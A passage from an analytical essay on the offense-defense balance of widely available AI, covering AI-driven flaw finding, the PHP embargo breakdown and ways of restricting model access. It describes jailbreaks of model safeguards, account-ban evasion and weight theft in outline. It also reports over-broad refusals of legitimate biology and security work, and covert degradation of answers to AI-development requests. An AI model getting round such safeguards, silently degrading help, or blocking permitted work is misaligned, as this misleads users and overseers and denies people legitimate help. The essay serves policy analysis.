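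Wroe thinks the exception for biology suggests that the whole strategy is unreliable, and asks why anyone should trust it for hacking if it fails for the most dangerous use. This seems hasty. People can repair software far more easily than they can protect human bodies, which is a principled reason to treat the two differently. But the exception does show that Zuckerberg has to make his case separately for each capability.

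Zuckerberg is also less consistent about delay than about biology. In his August essay, he warns that any policy that slows American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead. In a September post, he wrote that Meta had delayed its own Muse model for several months to work on safety and security (Zuckerberg, 2026). He can reply that a company's own decision differs from a rule imposed on everyone, and that his essay allows for more time when the American lead is long enough. But if Meta's delay was worthwhile, delaying a release by several months can't always be a mistake.

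Meta has a commercial interest in widening access to AI. Its apps had an average of 3.56 billion daily users in March 2026, Digital Trends reports, so it is unusually well placed to distribute AI to everyone. Platformer notes that Zuckerberg's proposals closely suit the company. Meta would benefit from faster data centre construction, looser limits on training data, and legal protection for distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

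Anthropic and OpenAI have commercial interests too, because they sell access to closed models, and free alternatives can take their customers and force down their prices. TechCentral.ie reports that advanced open models from China have already led American companies to cut prices. Rules against releasing powerful open-weight models would protect some of the income from closed ones. Each company's argument about safety therefore fits its business, which is a reason to check its factual claims carefully but doesn't determine whether they are true.

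The companies' views have also changed with their circumstances. OpenAI promised openness when it was a new non-profit and became more closed as its models improved. Zuckerberg championed open source in 2024, but in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). Meta announced Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, then returned to open weights in August.

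### When the argument works

The case for giving everyone a capability is strong when victims can recover from its misuse and when one defender's work protects many others. Defenders also need the capability early enough to act before attackers do, and the police need a fair chance of finding out who carried out an attack. If the aim is to limit the power of companies as well as criminals, people must be able to change suppliers or run a model themselves. All this assumes people can control the AI they are given.

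Legal advice and help with spotting fraud or repairing common software meet these conditions fairly well. The case is much weaker for attacks on old industrial equipment, because operators may take years to replace a vulnerable machine. Detailed help with making a dangerous virus does not meet the first condition, and would not meet it even if defenders had a thousand times as much computing power as the attacker.

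## Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

In hacking, AI now helps attackers more than it helps defenders who are slow to fix their systems, as many organisations are. Defenders who control their own software and can update it quickly may already be gaining more than attackers. The case for wide access depends on how many other defenders can become able to do the same, and on how much damage attackers do in the meantime. Fraud and biological attacks need separate answers, because software updates can't fix people's vulnerability to deception or disease.

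### Why attackers may gain first

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that when both sides of a conflict increase their efforts together, the growth often favours attack at first and defence later.

They compare defence to a wall along a border. A wall along half the border achieves little because the enemy can go round it, so finishing the wall more than doubles its value. France did not extend its Maginot Line of fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

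An attacker wants a software flaw that the defender hasn't found. When both sides search only a little, they are unlikely to find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it discovers. But a program has a limited number of flaws. As both sides get better at searching, the defender eventually finds almost all of them, leaving few that only the attacker knows about.

This works only if defenders can, in principle, cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could do so against missiles, because interceptors sometimes miss and would get in each other's way if the ship fired enough of them to form a solid wall. In their model of this case, doubling the missiles on both sides always doubles the expected number of hits.

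Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would guard against misuse. Attackers gain from a publication only if they can apply the knowledge and could not have got it otherwise. Those who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. Defenders gain if a remedy exists and they can spread it easily.

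Programmers can often write a repair for a software flaw within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. This is why security researchers usually tell a program's makers about a flaw privately and publish it once a repair is ready. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had borrowed this reasoning to justify publishing their own work, without checking that the same conditions held.

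### A toy model of repair

In a simplified version of Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, the number of flaws an attacker can use depends heavily on how many the defender repairs. If a program has V flaws, the attacker finds a share a of them, and the defender independently finds and repairs a share d, then the attacker can use V × a × (1 − d) flaws. With 100 flaws, the attacker can use 25 if each side finds half of them, 9 if each finds 90%, and about 1 if each finds 99%.

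The formula counts every flaw that defenders find as fixed. If they fix only a share r of the flaws they find, the number of usable flaws becomes V × a × (1 − r × d), which gives a very different result.

| Share of the 100 flaws that each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | If they repair 70% | If they repair half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 32.5 | 37.5 |
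| 90% | 9 | 33.3 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 30.4 | 50 |

Repairing flaws can matter more than finding them. Defenders who find 99 of 100 flaws leave the attacker 1 if they repair everything they find, but about 30 if they repair only 70% of it. If they repair half or less, giving both sides a better search tool helps the attacker, no matter how good the tool becomes.

The model leaves out several things. An attacker often needs only one good flaw, so even the lowest figure in the table does not mean the defender is safe. Programmers also add flaws as they write new code. And an attacker and a defender who use similar AI models may find the same flaws, so their discoveries would not be independent. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that such overlap favours the defender, who is then more likely to have repaired whatever the attacker finds. But it also makes any delay in repair more dangerous, because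 an attacker's AI can probably find a flaw once a defender's can.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and several said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model. In October Microsoft issued its largest update ever, for more than 1,400 flaws. According to the Center for AI Safety, Claude had apparently helped to find many of them.

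Repairs to open-source software have been much slower. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had repaired 75, or 14%. Across flaws of all severities, the share was only about 6%. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the company's count of 97 known repairs among 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects.

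Those percentages make the problem look worse than it was, because maintainers normally have 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and Anthropic probably missed some repairs that nobody announced. But the company concedes that it was adding work to an already overloaded system. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Businesses did better with a weaker model. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. So a company with paid programmers may be close to the table's column for complete repair, while a volunteer project using the same AI is far from it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) calls checking, reporting and repairing flaws the new bottleneck, and says the company will steadily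 move its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

Most of these counts come from Anthropic, which sells the tools. The outside reviews are good evidence that the flaws exist, but they don't show how many of those flaws attackers would ever have found or used.

### The patch gap

A software patch protects only the people who install it, and it also helps attackers. They can compare the old version of a program with the new one to find the flaw, then attack everyone who hasn't updated. This used to take scarce experts days or weeks. The WannaCry worm of 2017 appeared 59 days after Microsoft had released the patch that would have stopped it. The security company Mandiant analysed 25 flaws in 2020 and found that attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

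*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI shortens that time. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, gave Mythos Preview 18 fixes to one component of Firefox. It turned eight of them into working attacks, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Mozilla released the updated browser a median of 19 days after these fixes appeared in its public code. Firefox is among the faster programs to update.

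They then tried Windows, which is harder because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. The model produced eight complete attacks from 21 repairs, at an average cost of about $2,000. Xiao and colleagues compared the model's speed with a typical schedule for updating a company's computers, and concluded that it would have finished all eight attacks before any of those computers had received the repair.

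The researchers tested a component of Firefox on its own, which is easier to attack than the whole browser. A real attacker must also find targets and avoid detection. Anthropic's best public model at the time, Opus 4.8, completed only two of the Firefox attacks and none of the Windows ones, even with its safeguards off. But Anthropic has since released stronger Mythos models, so the times are probably shorter now.

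AI has widened what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone, because someone who could never have worked backwards from a fix to the flaw can now pay for a model to do it. The custom of publishing a fix and giving users several weeks to install it depended on attackers being slow. Mozilla has responded by moving its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now urges organisations to fix flaws within hours, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

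### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, defenders had to do this for a large part of the web at once. PHP runs on about 70% of the websites whose programming language analysts can identify, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, writes that people had suspected since 2004 that this kind of attack on PHP was possible, but nobody could make one work.

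In 2026, two teams turned the old weakness into an attack with AI's help. The security company Calif used OpenAI's models, and Google's security company Wiz used its own. In Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), Wiz's researchers say that such an attack had been at the edge of what people could practically do, and that frontier models had made it substantially easier. Both teams told PHP's developers privately. The developers began fixing two critical flaws and planned to release the fixes on 22 October. Until then, everyone who knew about the flaws was supposed to keep them secret under an embargo.

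On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a secure software supplier, that something serious was coming. That night Chainguard found the problem itself by giving a frontier model a very simple request, according to its head, Dan Lorenc, whose account Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces. An attacker who heard the same rumour could have done the same. Mowshowitz adds that Amazon saw signs of attacks as early as 17 October.

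The embargo then broke down in stages. On the afternoon of 20 October, the flaws' secret reference numbers spread on a web forum and social media, and PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day. That evening Calif accidentally published a video of its demonstration attack, and copies spread before it deleted the video. A researcher posted what were said to be full details and two working attacks, but iTnews could not confirm that the attacks worked (*Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken*, 2026).

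Chainguard released its repaired versions the next morning, more than six hours before the agreed time. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, complained that attackers could now study the repair while most users still couldn't get it, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). Lorenc apologised for the added stress. A model can build an attack in an hour, so six hours is a long time, but so much had leaked by then that it is hard to tell how much difference the early release made.

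The official patches came out on the afternoon of 21 October. British and American authorities advised organisations that could not install them to consider taking their systems offline. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, filtered out the known attacks for all its customers, including non-paying ones. Its chief executive said that attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions, but that count doesn't show how many succeeded. The Internet Archive saw attacks and went offline. Its staff used Claude to write patches for their older versions of PHP, tested them with simulated attacks by models running on their own computers, and had the site back online within a day.

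The Archive had to write its own repairs because the official updates covered only PHP 8.2 to 8.5. Mowshowitz quotes an analysis of 7.2 million leading PHP websites, which found that 46.1% of the sites that reveal their version were running an unsupported one. PHP's developers also published minimal repairs for three older versions, according to PHP's *News Archive* (2026), but as source code, which someone has to build into a working program. The computer forensics expert Hal Pomeranz told Help Net Security that many installations inside other products "will never be patched".

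On 19 November, PHP's developers released updates for seven more critical flaws, according to TecAdmin's *PHP Security Advisory Nov 2026* (2026). One of these flaws was left over from an incomplete fix in October. Defenders who fix flaws faster will sometimes fix them badly, and users then have to install a second update.

As far as anyone knows, defenders found the PHP flaws first and had fixes ready soon afterwards. They struggled to keep the flaws secret and get the fixes to users. Chainguard's overnight success also supports the idea that different people's models find the same flaws. A known flaw may therefore stay secret only until someone else learns roughly where to look.

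### Can defenders find and fix everything?

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory, defenders gain the advantage in the long run only if they can close nearly every gap. The UK AI Security Institute's hardest test shows that even a well-protected company may be far from doing so. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 attempts. The median run lasted about 15 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50.

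The models had to devise new techniques as they went, which no model had done in the institute's earlier tests. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons why a real attack would be harder. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and one of Windows' main protections was off. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a set-up error also gave the models more access than the institute intended, so they began as if they had already broken in. On the other hand, the institute thinks a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the results.

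The test measured only attack, so it doesn't show which side gains more. A company could pay the same $168 to have a model attack a copy of its own network, then fix whatever the model exploited. That would be good value for a bank with a security team, but of little use to a company with nobody to make the fixes.

The Center for AI Safety reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, now doubts that defenders can "just patch all the bugs", because models may find kinds of flaws that nobody plans for, including some in hardware. An alternative is to create fewer flaws, either by rewriting important software in languages that rule out common mistakes or by using formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. In October, Anthropic used formal verification on more than 100 open-source libraries and found flaws that trillions of test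 runs had missed. AI makes such proofs much cheaper, but Sundararajan points out that a proof is reliable only if its assumptions are correct. People must still check that the specification describes what they actually want. A verified program can also run on a computer that nobody has updated for years.

### Organisations that fall behind

Old, neglected systems are common outside large technology companies. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that the theory fits companies like Google, which will spend whatever it takes to match attackers, but not what they call trailing-edge organisations. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password).

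Murphy and Stone think this neglect may have been a reasonable gamble. Vulnerable organisations far outnumbered skilled attackers, so most were never worth a criminal's time. Much of the cost of a breach also fell on customers whose data leaked, not on the organisation that lost it. AI makes the gamble worse by lowering the cost of each attack. In the toy model, if the attacker and the defender each find 10% of the flaws, the attacker can use 9 of them. If the attacker's share rises to 90% and the defender's stays at 10%, the attacker can use 81.

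A school or a small water company depends on its suppliers to find and repair flaws, and then has to install the updates. A school can update its laptops fairly easily but may have no one whose main job is to do so. Updates are harder for a water company, because someone may need to stop a pump to update its controller. Xiao and colleagues note that industrial equipment and medical devices often have fixed maintenance times and software that only the manufacturer can change. Research that Murphy and Stone cite found that small organisations lack money for security and that many of them run critical infrastructure. Anthropic acknowledged that its first Glasswing partners included few from power, water or healthcare, though it added more in June.

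Such organisations would gain little from their own frontier model if nobody has time to act on its findings. They gain more when somebody else can repair their systems. Cloudflare, for example, protected its customers' websites from the PHP attacks without waiting for each owner to act, though the same approach does not work for a controller in a pumping station.

Murphy and Stone expect many trailing-edge organisations to invest more only after an attack hurts them. Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, urged security chiefs in October to ask their boards for help with "the basics" rather than AI, and guessed that they would have to hold on for about 18 months. That guess may be too short for equipment that stays in service for decades. Sundararajan sees a conflict of interest, since AI companies can sell protection against dangers that their own products increase.

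### Fraud and biology

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens and fraud by deceptive messages for future work. Fraud fits their model poorly because there is no fixed list of flaws to work through. Criminals who imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone exploit the habit of recognising people by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that this habit is useful and deeply rooted, so society can't remove it the way a programmer removes a faulty line of code. Everyone would have to become more suspicious, even of genuine calls.

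Software that detects AI-made voices offers limited protection against fraud, because fraudsters can test their fakes against a detector and keep those that pass. Shevlane and Dafoe add that using a detector on telephone calls might mean monitoring everybody's conversations, and that it would flag many innocent ones. Suppose 100 calls in a million are fraudulent and a detector is right 99% of the time. It would catch 99 of the frauds but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real.

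Defenders do better where the money has to pass through a bank. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped one bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone took over a customer's email account and made fake telephone calls. This is one case, chosen by the company that sells the model, but it illustrates the advantage banks have. They can check a payment without working out whether a voice was real, and can sometimes delay it while they ask the customer. AI probably favours fraudsters when they are talking to a victim, but banks that use it well can limit how much they steal.

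The balance in biology is worse for defenders once an attack has begun. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen helps them only if it leads to a treatment, test or vaccine in time. Shevlane and Dafoe note that HIV still had no vaccine when they wrote, decades after its discovery. They compare biology with nuclear weapons, where a design for a uranium enrichment machine doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Biology is less one-sided, because details of a virus can help people design a vaccine. But biology has no central provider that can protect everyone overnight, as Cloudflare could for websites.

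Before a biological attack, though, defenders have an advantage because the attacker needs materials and a laboratory. They lack this advantage in computing, where, as Murphy and Stone note, anyone can launch an attack from a laptop. Giving everyone equally good AI for biology would weaken the advantage by supplying some of the skill that attackers lack, but it would do much less to speed up the slow physical work of protecting people after an attack.

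## How can access be restricted, and do the restrictions hold?

The best restrictions on hosted models now stop most casual misuse and make serious misuse slower and more expensive. They are weakest against hostile states, which may be able to steal the model itself. Developers can tighten these restrictions, but then honest users, including some who are trying to stop attacks, get less help from the model.

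### The case for restriction

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can correct a mistake after release, but it cannot do so for copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and got it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new filter and had it in place for every user when the model returned on 1 July. Anthropic says the filter blocks that method more than 99% of the time.

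The developer can also choose who gets a new ability first. Even a restriction of a few months can do lasting good if defenders use the time to repair software flaws, because the flaws stay repaired once everyone else has a model that could have found them. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release theirs without safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies wrote in an open letter that there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences.

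Imperfect restrictions can still be worthwhile. If safeguards turn an afternoon's work into a month's, many criminals will give up, and the developer will have more chances to notice those who persist. Such delays matter most for biological attacks, because few other protections work before anyone falls ill.

### Refusals and filters

Besides training a model to refuse, developers filter requests and answers with smaller AI systems called classifiers. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests along with dangerous ones, and calls this a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers may get answers to the harmless requests but not the dangerous ones.

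Anthropic puts the Amazon researchers' method in this minor category because several weaker models could find the same flaws. More serious jailbreaks unlock one harmful behaviour, and the worst, called universal jailbreaks, unlock a whole class of them with a single method.

Outsiders in a bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak before Fable 5's release and found none, according to Anthropic. Another outside tester sent the model single harmful requests about hacking, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and it complied with none. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Safeguards had been patchier a year earlier. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that when the two companies tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 better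 aligned than its own models but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable to simulated misuse.

The 2026 results are encouraging, though the company that sells the model released most of them. A determined state could also easily spend more than a thousand hours on an attack. On RAND's scale, a hostile state can assign about 100 people to one operation for a year, and working normal days they would pass 1,000 hours on the second day. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It aims to make jailbreaking so slow and costly that it can detect an attacker before the method spreads.

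### Bans and stolen accounts

Detecting misuse is useful only if the developer can then act against the user. Suppose that a filter lets through 1% of an attacker's attempts, and that each blocked attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account banned. An attacker who is never banned will eventually succeed. With one account, the chance of succeeding before a ban is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%. With ten accounts, it rises to about 84%.

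Much therefore depends on how easily a banned user can come back. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and it received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. Most were attempts to find usable models, try stolen access keys or read exposed settings. That count doesn't show how many attackers there were or how often they succeed elsewhere. Someone who uses another person's access stays anonymous and avoids bans, while the owner pays for the computing.

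Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that groups that copy a model's abilities by training on its answers often use thousands of fake accounts. Stricter identity checks would help, but even a leading developer may not be ready to make them. In June, US export controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off its two newest models. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it blocked everyone from using them.

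Monitoring also conflicts with privacy, because many businesses don't want an AI company to store their data. Anthropic therefore lets business customers keep the records in cloud storage they control, where by default the customer's own staff do any human review. This works for a bank that wants to catch a rogue employee. Anthropic says it will still be able to detect and respond to misuse, but if the customer itself is malicious, its staff can't be relied on to review the records properly.

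### Giving defenders more than everyone else

In a staged release, a developer starts with a few users and widens access as it learns what they can do with the model. OpenAI did this with Astra, which it judged to have reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. In September it announced a broad release but at first limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A staged release only delays wider access to such abilities, and a competitor's release can shorten the delay.

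Differential access, a 2025 framework for developers, adds the question of which defenders should get access first. Its premise is that developers tend to look at how criminals might use an ability without asking who needs it for protection. If they withhold it from everyone, attackers who steal or build something similar will face defenders who have never used it. The framework has developers rate a model's hacking skills in each area from 0 (none) to 6 (those of a well-resourced state) and use the highest score. They then consider how securely each group of defenders could use the model and how many other people depend on that group. Based on these assessments, they choose one of three approaches or combine them.

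| Approach | Suited to | Who gets the capability | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk capabilities | Everyone, with extra help such as funding for important defenders | Malicious actors get it too, and nobody oversees its use |
| Manage access | Medium-risk capabilities | Verified defenders, in tiers; everyone else gets a version with safeguards | Vetting is slow and complicated, and small organisations may lose out |
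| Deny by default | The highest-risk capabilities, such as those that would let a criminal gang operate like a state | A few carefully chosen defenders, under close monitoring | Most defenders go without, and thieves will target the chosen few |

Deny by default still gives the capability to some defenders. In the strictest version, a government or developer keeps the model to itself and runs simulated attacks for others. A power company could then learn its own weak points without having access to the model.

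Project Glasswing began near this end of the range. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving Claude Mythos Preview to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that the organisations could scan open-source code as well as their own systems, and that the partners were to share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

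In June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. It chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the new partners supply code that runs inside other organisations' systems. Including these suppliers is a sensible way to ration a scarce capability, because one repair by a supplier can protect thousands of customers who will never use Mythos themselves.

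Glasswing still leaves out nearly everyone. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks said that giving a capability to only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Anthropic partly agrees, since it expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools. If the number were 200,000, Glasswing would have reached one in a thousand. Simon Willison, a software developer who was not a partner, nevertheless thought the restriction was a reasonable trade-off. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), he acknowledges that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but judges the risks credible because respected security professionals were also warning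 about them.

### One model in several versions

Anthropic moved towards managed access in June, when it split one underlying model into Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted users. The split lets it lift one set of safeguards for a vetted user while keeping the others. Under its plans, a security team would get help with hacking its own systems but not with research biology, and a biologist would get the reverse. Anthropic can also change the limits on the public version. It blocked Fable 5 from searching for software flaws, then allowed Fable 5.1 to look for them but not to write attacks that use them.

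OpenAI's counterpart is called Trusted Access for Cyber. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version for security work, it was expanding the scheme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines to write a working demonstration of a known flaw. For verified defenders, the same model writes one but won't run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only a small group can use, will do both. OpenAI says this version is mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, not more capable.

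Verification shows who users are, but doesn't prove that they own the system they want to test. A dishonest employee of an approved company could use the model to attack a competitor's systems. OpenAI's safeguards for verified defenders still block attacks on other people's systems, and the company says that widening access will require more confidence about which systems users target and whether they have permission.

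Both companies also let customers benefit from the stronger abilities without giving them full control of the model. Business customers outside Anthropic's verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans code for flaws and tracks the repairs, Help Net Security reports. OpenAI lets vetted security firms build its more permissive GPT-5.5 into the products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). This is probably the most promising way to reach small organisations, because they get the protection without passing a vetting process or employing anyone who knows how to use the model.

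Unauthorized users have already gained access to a restricted model at least once, if press reports are right. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They reportedly didn't use it for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, said such a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. If each of 2,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in over a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 86%.

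According to the same account, the group still had access about two weeks later. This is more worrying than the leak itself, because the case for hosted models depends on developers noticing intruders and cutting them off.

### Stealing the model, or the means to run one

Andrew Rubin, the head of the security company Illumio, doubts that serious attackers will bother trying to get past safeguards. In Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*, he predicts that they will go "straight after the capability itself". If attackers steal a model's weights, the developer has no more control over those weights than if it had published them.

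RAND's study of how to protect weights (2024) set out five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker. For one type of attack on a developer's software, it estimated that an amateur would have less than a 20% chance of success and the most capable states more than 80%. It advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to them, and prepare for disloyal staff. By May 2025 Anthropic required two people to authorise certain actions and monitored how much data left its systems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude 4 with new safety measures targeting CBRN misuse*. Such monitoring may help staff notice a theft, because weights are very large files.

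These measures are probably not enough against a state. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five levels, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced techniques, and that no leading developer had reached the level required. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told the Financial Times that companies would need to isolate their systems from outside networks and limit what employees can see. That could slow their research, so no company has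 much incentive to go first.

A state that stole a frontier model would probably keep it for itself, so criminals would not automatically get access to it. But defenders would face an opponent whose use of the model nobody could monitor or cut off.

Governments can also limit access to computing power. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so export controls can slow a hostile state building its own model. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, and smugglers can supply some of them. A customer in a restricted country can also rent computing power from a data centre elsewhere. To prevent this, governments would have to make cloud companies verify their customers' identities and watch for very large jobs. These measures would do little to stop ordinary criminals. The hacker whose agents broke into more than 100 companies'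 websites in the autumn of 2026 spent about $5,000 on AI, far too little to stand out among a cloud company's customers.

### When safeguards block the wrong people

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so it passed many ordinary questions about symptoms and test results to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that an update in August reduced these diversions by about 85%. Scientists still could not use Fable 5 for professional biology or drug development, because harmful and beneficial research can look almost identical. For example, scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash, and they have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it.

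Blocks on security work have fallen too. Anthropic told users of its programming tool to expect about 60% fewer blocks with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5, and it counted about 60% fewer again with Fable 5.2. If both figures applied to the same users, about 16 of every 100 original blocks would remain. The figures cover different mixes of products, so the true number may differ, but the early safeguards clearly blocked a great deal of legitimate work.

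Users who know that a safeguard has been triggered can at least look elsewhere. At launch, Fable 5 also had limits on helping people develop frontier AI models, and users weren't told when these applied. Anthropic estimated that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that, after complaints, Anthropic made them visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". The apology was due, because a researcher who unknowingly gets a deliberately worse answer may build on the mistake for weeks.

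Hosted models refused to help Hugging Face analyse an attack on its own servers. In July, the computer scientist Andrew Ng drew on that case in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* to argue for putting more effort into responsible use than into making models safe. He compares AI to a hammer, which helps or harms depending mostly on the person holding it. Ng accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests. He also accuses some companies of stoking fear to win rules that would hold back their open-weight competitors.

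Unlike a hammer's manufacturer, the developer of a hosted model can see what its customers do, an important difference that the hammer comparison leaves out. Ng's argument about filters is stronger, since even a very sophisticated filter can't distinguish an investigator from an attacker who sends the same text. Telling them apart requires knowing who they are and what they have permission to do, which vetted access is meant to establish.

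That reply is right in principle, but defenders need vetted access before an emergency, and Hugging Face got it only afterwards. Many defenders also don't qualify. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only a set of American organisations could use it, though the company said it was working with the US government to include others. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project outside the US may have no institution to vouch for them. Until such people can get approval quickly, Ng's argument for open-weight models remains strong in their case.

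### Keeping a discovery secret

Anthropic and OpenAI went further in December 2026 and restricted access to their findings as well as to the models that had helped produce them. In their joint statement, they said the weaknesses they had found in some of the internet's cryptography lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and don't share these weaknesses. The companies consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when, and withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards so that their models, including internal ones, won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

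The secrecy is meant to give everyone time to switch to the new standards. Both companies now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American intelligence agency that protects government secrets, called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

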